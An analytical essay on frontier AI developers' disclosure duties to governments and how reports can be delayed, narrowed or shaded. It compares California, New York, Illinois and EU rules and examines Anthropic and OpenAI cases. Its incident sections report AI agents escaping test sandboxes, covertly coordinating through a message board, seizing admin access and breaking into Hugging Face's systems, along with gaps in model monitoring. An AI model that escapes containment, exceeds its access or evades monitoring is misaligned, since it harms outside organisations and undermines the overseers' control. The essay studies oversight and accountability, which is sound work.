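# Why AI developers might delay, narrow or shade what they tell governments

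## What AI developers must and may tell governments

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They learn what a new model can do, and how it goes wrong, before anyone else, so governments depend heavily on what they disclose. Developers must disclose some information by law, and they provide some on request and some unprompted. The legal duties are recent and patchy. California's law has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union has its own rules, while the US federal government relies on a voluntary arrangement that it settled in August 2026.

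### What a developer learns first

During and after training, a developer's staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, and "red-team" the model by trying to provoke dangerous or forbidden behavior. The results are often the first evidence that a model can, for example, break into a well-defended computer network or give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Only the developer has these results unless it has invited outside testers.

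Much of the later evidence also arises inside the company, because developers use models for their own coding and research before releasing them, and sometimes without ever releasing them. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and the models used internally to be more capable than any available to the public. Those models may also run with fewer safeguards, since testing the upper limit of a model's ability can require turning off the usual filters. If AI speeds up AI research, the gap between what the company knows and what outsiders know would grow further.

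In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability, agents built on two models, one of them unreleased, escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the breach and announced it on July 16. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. Even then, outsiders could not tell how strong the test environment had been, what prompts the agents had received or how long the company took to notice. The theft of a model is similarly hard for outsiders to see. If someone copies its weights, the numerical parameters produced by training that are in effect the model, most of the traces are in the developer's own logs.

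In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) listed what developers could usefully report. The list covers current and planned training runs (architecture, computing power, data, methods), safety test results, harmful incidents, near misses, and signs of dangerous abilities such as deception or weapons development. It also covers the company's safeguards and failures of its own procedures. Only governments would receive the commercially sensitive material on training, while other participating developers and independent experts would also see the material on risks and safeguards. They conceded that the two kinds of material are hard to separate, since a new technique for making a model behave well can be both a safeguard and part of what makes the model capable.

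### The case for telling governments early

Governments can act on some risks that companies cannot. An agency with national-security expertise can judge how much a model's new hacking or biological ability matters and propose further tests or countermeasures. This is far more useful before the model goes on sale than after.

Reporting can also lead to better law, though more slowly. Kolt and colleagues recall that early drafts of the EU's AI Act failed to address foundation models, the general-purpose models that most current AI products are built on. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators may inspect new aircraft technology, and with finance, where regulators get privileged access to new products. They also hope that reporting would make developers more careful, since outside experts could check the companies' claims. Kolt and colleagues argue mostly by analogy and offer little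 evidence of how well reporting has worked in those industries. Still, three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, which would have had to report.

Kolt and colleagues give several reasons a developer might resist reporting. Rivals could learn commercially sensitive details, the company's reputation could suffer, a report could add to its legal exposure, and no company wants to report alone while its competitors stay silent. Developers might also report inaccurately or incompletely, by accident or on purpose, and a duty to hand over test results could deter some of them from testing rigorously. The paper's proposed remedies include sending the most sensitive material only to selected agencies, safe harbors (rules that remove or reduce liability for those who meet stated conditions), and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

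*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) responded to a request for advice that Governor Gavin Newsom made in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. It found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish information about their systems and others can check it independently. Reports of adverse events would show officials which harms existing agencies can deal with and where those agencies lack authority. The report took no position on any bill, but the legislative findings in SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the report, repeat one of its principles almost word for word. The report's principle on adverse events concerns the effects of models after deployment, whereas SB 53 also covers models in internal use.

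### A federal duty, now gone

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about the training of powerful models, who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-team tests. The requirement applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. Kolt and colleagues noted at the time that the order did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

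### The three state laws

State law still uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more computing power than that, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large ones must also send that office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

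Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

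The threshold for "catastrophic risk" is also high. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading the control of its developer or user.

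The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a de facto national standard because the developers they cover operate in all three states.

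The three states differ most in how quickly a developer must report an incident. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The incident form is brief in every state and covers the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

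New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, that office has broad rulemaking authority and may add reporting requirements. In Illinois, the state emergency management agency and the attorney general both receive incident reports. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the act's transparency rules. The auditor may see unredacted material, but the state receives a redacted copy of the audit report, so the auditor will know more than the officials.

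Information given to one office may not reach others. All three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws, under which anyone can request documents that a government holds. Officials in California and Illinois may forward incident reports to the federal government, but the acts don't give them the same power to forward the internal-use summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may read. New York's office may forward both. Arnold and Llerena find the restriction on the summaries confusing because assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information that matters for national security, where the federal government is usually the one that can act.

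Each act also lets the state designate a federal standard for incident reporting that is at least as strict as its own. A developer that follows the federal standard then satisfies the state duty. New York would still require copies, and Illinois would accept only a federal regime that included independent audits.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. This requirement took effect in August 2025, and the act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce it. A Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, gives the details. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, signatories must report an incident within 2 to 15 days depending on its severity,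 send updates every four weeks until they have resolved it, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The European reports must also contain much more than the American ones. A company could complete the Californian form in a paragraph, but a European report must set out the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the corrective action and the root cause. The signatory must also keep the documentation for at least five years.

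### Voluntary channels and subpoenas

The current US federal arrangement rests on an executive order of June 2, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the order rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance of models. It directs the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for identifying models with advanced cyber abilities. The government then invites the developers of those models to give it up to 30 days of access before release, and to help choose partners who will get early access to protect critical infrastructure. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that the administration had finished the framework and would discuss it with industry the next day. The White House official who confirmed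 this gave no details of the framework.

This kind of access can be more useful than a written report because officials can test the model themselves. But the order covers only cyber abilities and models on their way to release. Greenberg Traurig's account of it mentions no request for developers to report accidents or reveal models they mean to keep for internal use.

Some developers have made voluntary promises. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had committed to notifying a US government body if a model needed protections above the second level of its internal safety scale. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to share relevant information" with the authorities if a model reached a critical level of ability and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Google DeepMind's wording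 lets the company decide whether the risk is material, whether its safeguards are sufficient and which information is relevant.

Developers can also brief governments informally. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, describes a developer telling an agency about a novel ability or early red-team findings on terms that suit both sides. Such exchanges depend on trust, and the Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns that they stop quickly if participants expect penalties, lawsuits or a competitive loss.

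A subpoena lets the government, rather than the developer, choose the subject. It is a binding demand for documents or testimony, which the recipient can contest in court. Congressional committees, grand juries and many federal and state agencies can issue one. Its weakness is that an official has to know there is something to ask about. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the records behind a report, although the attorney general can sue over violations. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers because officials will often not know which details they need until after a serious event.

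| Channel | Who discloses what | To whom | By when | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (incidents) | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, for imminent danger to life | Yes |
| California, SB 53 (internal use) | Large frontier developers: summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Yes |
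| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents: 72 hours (24 for imminent danger). Summaries: every three months or on an agreed schedule | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Emergency management agency; incidents and audits also to the attorney general | As in New York; audits yearly | From January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
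| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models: serious incidents | AI Office | For signatories of the Code, 2 to 15 days, then updates and a final report | Yes |
| US framework under the June 2026 order | Developers of models with advanced cyber abilities: access to the model | Federal government | Up to 30 days before release | Final since August 2026; voluntary |
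| Subpoena | Any recipient: the documents or testimony demanded | The body that issued it | The date in the demand | Yes, case by case |

### What the developer decides for itself

Under the state laws, many of the decisive judgments fall to the company that has to report. It must first decide whether an event qualifies. Three of the four categories require someone to have been hurt, or harm from a catastrophic risk to have occurred. As written, none of the three acts appears to require a report when someone steals a frontier model's weights and nobody is injured. (SB 53 uses a wider definition, which counts property damage, in the part that settles which employees receive whistleblower protection.)

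The fourth category, deception, does not require an injury, but all its conditions need interpretation. A model that breaks its developer's rules may be deceiving the developer, or may just be using every means available to finish a task. Whether a test was "designed to elicit" the behavior depends on how broadly one describes the behavior. The company must also state on the form why the incident qualifies, so filing under this category comes close to admitting that its model has raised the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought it far from clear that even the Hugging Face attack met all the conditions. They object that officials need a report to judge whether an event was deceptive or dangerous, but the law makes that judgment a condition for reporting.

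The Frontier Model Forum would keep the definitions narrow and leave most near misses to voluntary channels. It argues that broad definitions would bury serious reports among trivial ones, and that companies afraid of triggering a formal duty would share less informally. The concern about volume seems weaker here than in most industries, because few companies train models above 10²⁶ operations and each report is short. The concern about informal sharing is harder to dismiss. The Forum also wants definitions precise enough for every company to apply in the same way. The deception category is narrow, but it is too vague to do well by that standard.

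The company also has considerable influence over when the reporting period starts. California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident". Since that phrase names a legal category, a developer could argue that it discovers such an incident only when its lawyers conclude that the event fits. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. The "or" leaves some room for argument about which date governs when the two differ. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test, which gives a company the least room to argue for a later start because it depends on the facts the company had rather than what it concluded from them.

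Even so, a developer that monitors its internal use loosely will notice fewer of those facts. For the deception category, the facts must also support a belief about catastrophic risk, which could take weeks of analysis. The Forum asks for timelines that allow for this analysis and warns that short ones produce premature and unreliable reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could send a simple notice first and a full account later where rapid reporting would interfere with containing an incident.

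Developers have the most discretion over the internal-use summaries. A developer must send "a summary of any assessment", but none of the three acts sets a minimum length or lists required contents, and a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarize. Each act requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess the risks of internal use, and to follow it (in Illinois from 2028), but the company writes that framework itself. Arnold and Llerena see an incentive here to skip assessments or make them less rigorous, which is close to what Kolt and colleagues feared in 2024. In California the developer can also replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by informing the office in writing, while in New York and Illinois the agency has to agree.

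Developers have similar discretion over incident reports. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. The main limit is that all three acts ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A two-page summary that omits the most worrying test result might break that ban, depending on whether the omission makes the rest misleading, which an agency with only the summary would struggle to judge.

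## Delay, narrowing and shading defined

A summary that omits the worst test result can still be true in every sentence. A developer that wants to keep something from a government may therefore not need to lie. It can do any of the following instead:

- Delay means telling the government something true and complete later than the developer could reasonably have told it.
- Narrowing means leaving out relevant matter, often by reading a duty or a question as tightly as its words allow.
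- Shading means choosing wording, emphasis or framing that makes true information look less serious than the developer believes it is.

Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally in January, expecting it to save its researchers a little time. By March 10, the staff have measured and rechecked the effect, and they agree that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as before. Officials would want to know this, because dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than anyone has planned for. The company sends California its next summary of internal-use risk assessments on March 31.

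The company delays if it saves the finding for the June summary. The state then gets the whole story, three months late.

The developer narrows what it reports if it sends the March summary on time but leaves out the finding, reasoning that the law covers catastrophic risk and a faster research department is a matter of productivity. It could also narrow its answer to an official who asks whether any model can do research on its own. "No" may be true, since people still choose the experiments, but the official learns nothing about the doubling.

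A developer shades its account if it tells the government in a summary that a model "gives useful help with some research tasks" while its board is warned in a memo that the safety team can no longer keep up.

An outsider would need different evidence to establish delay, narrowing and shading. Delay depends on when the company could reasonably have reported, and narrowing on whether the omitted information could have changed what an official concluded or did. Neither requires a bad motive, because a badly organized company delays and one with cautious lawyers may narrow out of habit. Shading requires evidence of what the developer believed, which is hard to determine when a company's researchers may be alarmed while its lawyers are unpersuaded. The practical test is to compare the report with what the people responsible for it knew and accepted when they wrote it.

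### What the terms exclude

Lying means saying something one believes is false. The company in the example would be lying if it wrote that no model had changed the pace of its research. The state laws' ban on materially false or misleading statements plainly covers that lie, and it might cover the "useful help" wording too.

Honest ignorance is also different, since a developer can't report what it doesn't know. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks its models had posed from February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of it, the report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) that the company had not noticed earlier. Only the time between noticing the gap and disclosing it could count as delay.

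Waiting until the facts are solid is harder to distinguish from delay. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a disclosure that was incomplete because it was made quickly. On July 30 the company announced three incidents in which its Claude models, during tests of hacking ability, had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts with a quick method so that it could disclose the incidents soon. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident in them, dating from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It published the fuller account on September 9.

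If Anthropic had held everything back until September, the first account would have been complete but would have come almost six weeks later. That would have been delay if the extra checking could not have changed what readers needed to do. A developer has a good reason to wait while it is still checking whether an incident happened. Once it knows the incident happened and is only counting how many times, it can report at once and mark the count as provisional.

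Finally, SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the redactions and the reasons for them as far as those concerns allow. Unlike narrowing, redaction lets readers see that something is missing, but it can still mislead if the remaining text gives a more favorable picture than the full version. One remedy is for someone who has seen both versions to tell readers whether the difference matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, does this with a "redaction summary statement". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

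### Not looking

A developer can delay, narrow or shade a disclosure only if it has something to disclose. It can also avoid producing the evidence it would have to report. In the example, managers might hear researchers remark on how fast the work is going and decide not to measure its speed. The March summary would then be prompt, complete and candid about everything the company had assessed. The state laws do not prevent this, because they require summaries only of assessments that exist.

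Tests take money and staff time, and nobody can run all of them, so skipping a test counts as withholding only if the developer had reason to suspect a problem, could have checked with reasonable effort and expense, and held off at least partly because it would have had to report the answer. The January incident at Anthropic sat in the company's logs for months. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone was avoiding it, and the later search was far larger than a company trying not to know would have run, though that account is the company's own.

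Not looking may be the most harmful of the four practices, because without a test there is no finding to uncover, and the developer's own safety staff know as little as the government does. A developer that delays, narrows or shades what it reports still has the full finding, which might come out through an auditor, a subpoena or an employee.

### Patterns from older industries

Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, sort the ways in which companies obstruct knowledge of risk into four types, drawing on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals. Well-known episodes from those industries illustrate each type:

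- Information generation: influencing what research takes place and how. In an internal memo of 1968, research staff at Philip Morris mentioned a gentlemen's agreement among tobacco companies not to do biological studies in their own laboratories, and suspected that some rivals were breaking it.
- Information visibility: controlling what the company shares, both internally and with outsiders. In 1981 DuPont learned that the industrial chemical PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The US Environmental Protection Agency alleged in 2004 that DuPont had unlawfully failed to report this, and the company settled the next year without admitting liability.
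- Perceived credibility: shaping how people interpret evidence and whether they trust it. A large trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on Merck's painkiller Vioxx than among those on an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. In 2001 the Food and Drug Administration warned Merck that its promotion of Vioxx minimized potentially serious findings.
- Information acknowledgment: avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The general counsel of one of those companies had written in 1963 that it was.

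Not looking belongs under information generation, as does designing a test so weak that it finds little. Delay and narrowing both control visibility. Shading mostly falls under credibility, although that type also includes attacks on other people's evidence. Acknowledgment is harder to match to one term, because refusing to call an event a critical safety incident is narrowing, while denying what a company's own staff have concluded may be lying.

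The typology covers sharing within a company, which the definitions could miss. If the researchers who measured the doubling never told the team that writes to California, the team's report would omit the most important fact. From the state's side this would be narrowing, even though everyone who worked on the report told all they knew.

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) says that tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years and predicts that AI developers will face similar incentives. The prediction seems right, but developers' behavior so far looks more mixed, since they have published a good deal of unflattering material about their own models, including some in the cases below.

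### Anthropic's risk report and its letter to Congress

METR has read both the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 report and a fuller internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophe from its models' misbehavior as low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

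By the definitions above, this looks like narrowing in public disclosure, though some facts count against that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a detailed appendix on monitoring, with a section on its limitations. The headings listed in Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), include one about an episode of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Examples of how monitoring fails might also help someone evade it, which would be a legitimate reason to withhold them. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did neither. Whether Anthropic also narrowed what it told the government depends on what officials received, and California keeps developers' internal-use summaries confidential.

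A second difference between the two versions closely resembles the invented example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The internal version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

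The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because 2 is also the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

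The public sentence was defensible as a statement of the central estimate. It is still a fairly good candidate for mild shading, because the internal version records what the company believed, and the company left the part that bore on the threshold out of the public version. Nobody outside the company could have made this comparison without the internal version.

Both of those examples concern what Anthropic told the public. Its letter to Congress about the incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems is more direct evidence. According to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, the letter described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Calvin's criticism, which adds that the company later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief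 executive, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

The misconfiguration was real. Anthropic explains that Claude was told in the test setup that it had no internet access when it did. But the letter also gave Congress a conclusion about the model. That was shading if the people who wrote it privately found the model's behavior more troubling than they let on, and a mistake if they believed what they wrote and later changed their minds. The retraction is consistent with either explanation.

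### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year by not following the safety framework it had written under that law (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In the framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to rate each new model from one to three in four categories: cyber offense, chemical to nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any of these ratings.

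OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had published evaluations of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explains how its existing practices match particular legal requirements. This answers part of the charge, because OpenAI gave Astra the highest cyber rating, "critical", under the older framework, and a company hiding bad results would be unlikely to do that. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment of loss of control, and OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment in July.

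That omission has at least three possible explanations. OpenAI may have assessed loss of control and kept the result to itself, which would be narrowing. It may have chosen not to assess it because it did not want the answer, which would be not looking. Or one team may have written a framework for the regulators while the people who prepare releases kept using the old one. The third could still be a violation, since the law requires a developer to follow its framework whatever its reason for departing from it. The difference matters a great deal to the government because California could request an assessment only in the first case, since none would exist in the other two.

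### What a transparency score can show

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) gives a broader view of the industry than individual cases do. It scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about the resources used to build their main models, the models themselves and how the models are used after release. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

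The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because the index changed its criteria and added companies. Some of the fall was real, though, because some companies had stopped publishing certain information. The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models. Most published test results, but often with too little detail about the methods for others to repeat the tests.

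The index measures public disclosure, so it is only indirect evidence about what governments learn. A developer might refuse to publish its training data but show it to officials in confidence, which is roughly the split that Kolt and colleagues proposed. Or it might tell officials no more than it tells the public. Scores differed widely between companies, and Wan and colleagues conclude that they mostly reflect the priority each company gives to transparency, much more than any industry-wide pressure. If the same is true of voluntary disclosure to governments, officials would learn a lot from some developers and very little from others.

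### Telling motive from muddle

The best evidence of motive is a record made at the time. An email that proposes holding a finding until after a launch would settle most arguments about delay, and an internal draft that is blunter than the final report is good evidence of shading. Outsiders rarely see either, but they can look for patterns. A merely disorganized company should sometimes report too much, or describe an event as worse than it was, so errors that always favor the company are suspicious. It is also suspicious when a company announces good results within days but takes weeks to check bad ones. OpenAI's missing ratings form something of a pattern, since omitting them from three releases in a row is unlikely to be a slip, but OpenAI would also have omitted them if it firmly believed the older framework was enough.

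These tests need more cases than are available, because there are few developers and few known incidents, and officials keep most reports confidential. Many statements about risk are also too vague to compare with anything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about loss-of-control risk are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Nobody can show that a company has understated a risk if it never gave a definite estimate. Silence is also hard to interpret, because in formal models an audience can infer something from it only when they have some idea of whether the company has anything to tell.

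Good and bad motives can also lead to the same action. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. That is a serious reason, particularly for anyone who fears a race between developers. But a company that wanted to hide how fast it was moving could give the same reason and redact the same material. The people who made the decision may not themselves know how much each motive influenced them.

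Bommasani and colleagues note that litigation revealed what the tobacco companies had known, but only after devastating damage to public health. Lawsuits might also reveal what an AI developer knew when it delayed, narrowed or shaded a report. They would reveal less about a developer that had never run the test, unless someone had written down why.

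## What OpenAI disclosed after its agents attacked Hugging Face

The public record of what the developer knew and whom it told is fuller for this attack than for any other AI accident. OpenAI made most of its disclosures to the public, but officials relied on them too. By November 2026, California's attorney general was suing the company and accusing it of withholding information, among other things. OpenAI was candid in some respects, but some of its wording looks like shading. At several points, the evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI chose to withhold information or didn't have it.

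### When OpenAI knew

The most detailed dates are in the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules and use an improvised message board, where agents working on separate tasks left each other notes.
- June 27: a security alert led responders to the message board. They traced it to a test of hacking ability and advised that the test could continue.
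- July 5: after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI told the maker of the software about the flaw on July 6 and restarted its hacking tests on July 7.
- July 11 to 13: agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI did not notice.
- July 17: the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.
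- July 19: an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network started an investigation.
- July 20: staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry.
- July 21: OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI announced its agents' involvement one day after making the connection, which is prompt by any standard. It apparently did not know they were responsible during the week between the break-in and the discovery. It asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data were safe, which it would have had little reason to do if it had known. Hugging Face did not know either, and wrote in its July 16 announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted, that it had not yet identified the model behind the attack.

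The weeks before the attack are harder to classify. Some staff had known since late May that an agent had reached the internet, and others had known about the message board since June 27. Yet the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not realize that the board existed or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If that is right, the company had information that its decision-makers lacked, as in the invented example of researchers who never tell the team that writes to California. No known law required OpenAI to report these early signs to a government. The company concedes that some of these signs should have led it to act sooner.

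OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By July 5 the company had good reason to watch the tests more closely. Nothing public suggests that anyone left the monitors off to avoid having something to report, so the evidence supports carelessness better than deliberate avoidance.

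### The July statements

OpenAI (2026) plainly accepted responsibility in its first statement, on July 21. It called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", named one of the two models and said it had reduced their safeguards for the test. It also described its findings as preliminary.

Some of the wording is less straightforward. The title describes OpenAI and Hugging Face as partners addressing a security incident and does not say that one had attacked the other. A passage about agents running code on Hugging Face's servers ends with the sentence "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." Most readers would conclude that OpenAI had spotted the attack, but its staff had noticed activity on OpenAI's own network six days after the intrusion ended, and they confirmed the link by comparing findings with Hugging Face. The sentence is defensible if "this anomalous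 activity" means the activity inside OpenAI. It is still the clearest example of shading in the July statements, though a small one, because the next paragraph credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on its own systems.

The statement also left out the warnings of May, June and early July. On July 5, OpenAI had opened a security incident over the same internal service that the agents later used to reach the internet, so its security team could have quickly connected that incident to the attack. Omitting the incident was narrowing if the statement's writers knew about it and thought it relevant. They may not have known, since they were writing within a day or so of learning that OpenAI was involved.

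Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided reporters' questions about the attack at a media event on July 23, saying the company was still investigating. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. When Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack the following week, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own earlier post (Fortune, 2026), although OpenAI had also contributed to Hugging Face's account.

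One of those bullet points, dated July 28, reads: "No models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face." That sentence covers only the attack on Hugging Face. According to the August report, agents built on another unreleased model had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on July 19, and that model came from the same family as Astra, the company's next product. OpenAI stresses that it was a distinct model with different later training and was not itself meant for release. Even so, someone reading the July sentence would have thought the incident had nothing to do with the company's next product. This was narrowing if OpenAI had identified the model by July 28, but the report does not give the date of that discovery.

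Another bullet point said models had used other people's exposed login details in "a small number of cases", involving four accounts connected with the Hugging Face attack and a few more from other tests. OpenAI added that its review so far had found nothing else as severe. Given what it later told California, "a small number of cases" now looks too reassuring. But ignorance seems a likelier explanation than deliberate understatement, because the review was only about a week old and the company said it was still finding cases. The number of accounts may also differ from the number of incidents.

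### Which authorities OpenAI told

According to a letter that 15 state attorneys general sent in August, Hugging Face went to the FBI before OpenAI had worked out its own role, so the FBI first learned of the attack from the victim. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an article by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. KQED was writing in the week of the July 21 announcement, so some contact took place within days. In KQED's account, the spokesperson named no agency and gave no date.

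California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item relaying Politico's reporting. His statement doesn't establish who contacted whom. OpenAI may have called officials on July 20, or they may have learned of its role from the blog post. There could have been a delay of a day or so in telling the government, or none.

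It is also unknown whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53. If the attack was a critical safety incident and OpenAI discovered this on July 20, the report was due by August 4. The state's emergency office, Cal OES, accepts these reports in confidence, and even a voluntary report would be exempt from public-records requests. OpenAI might also have described the research model in one of its summaries of internal-use risk.

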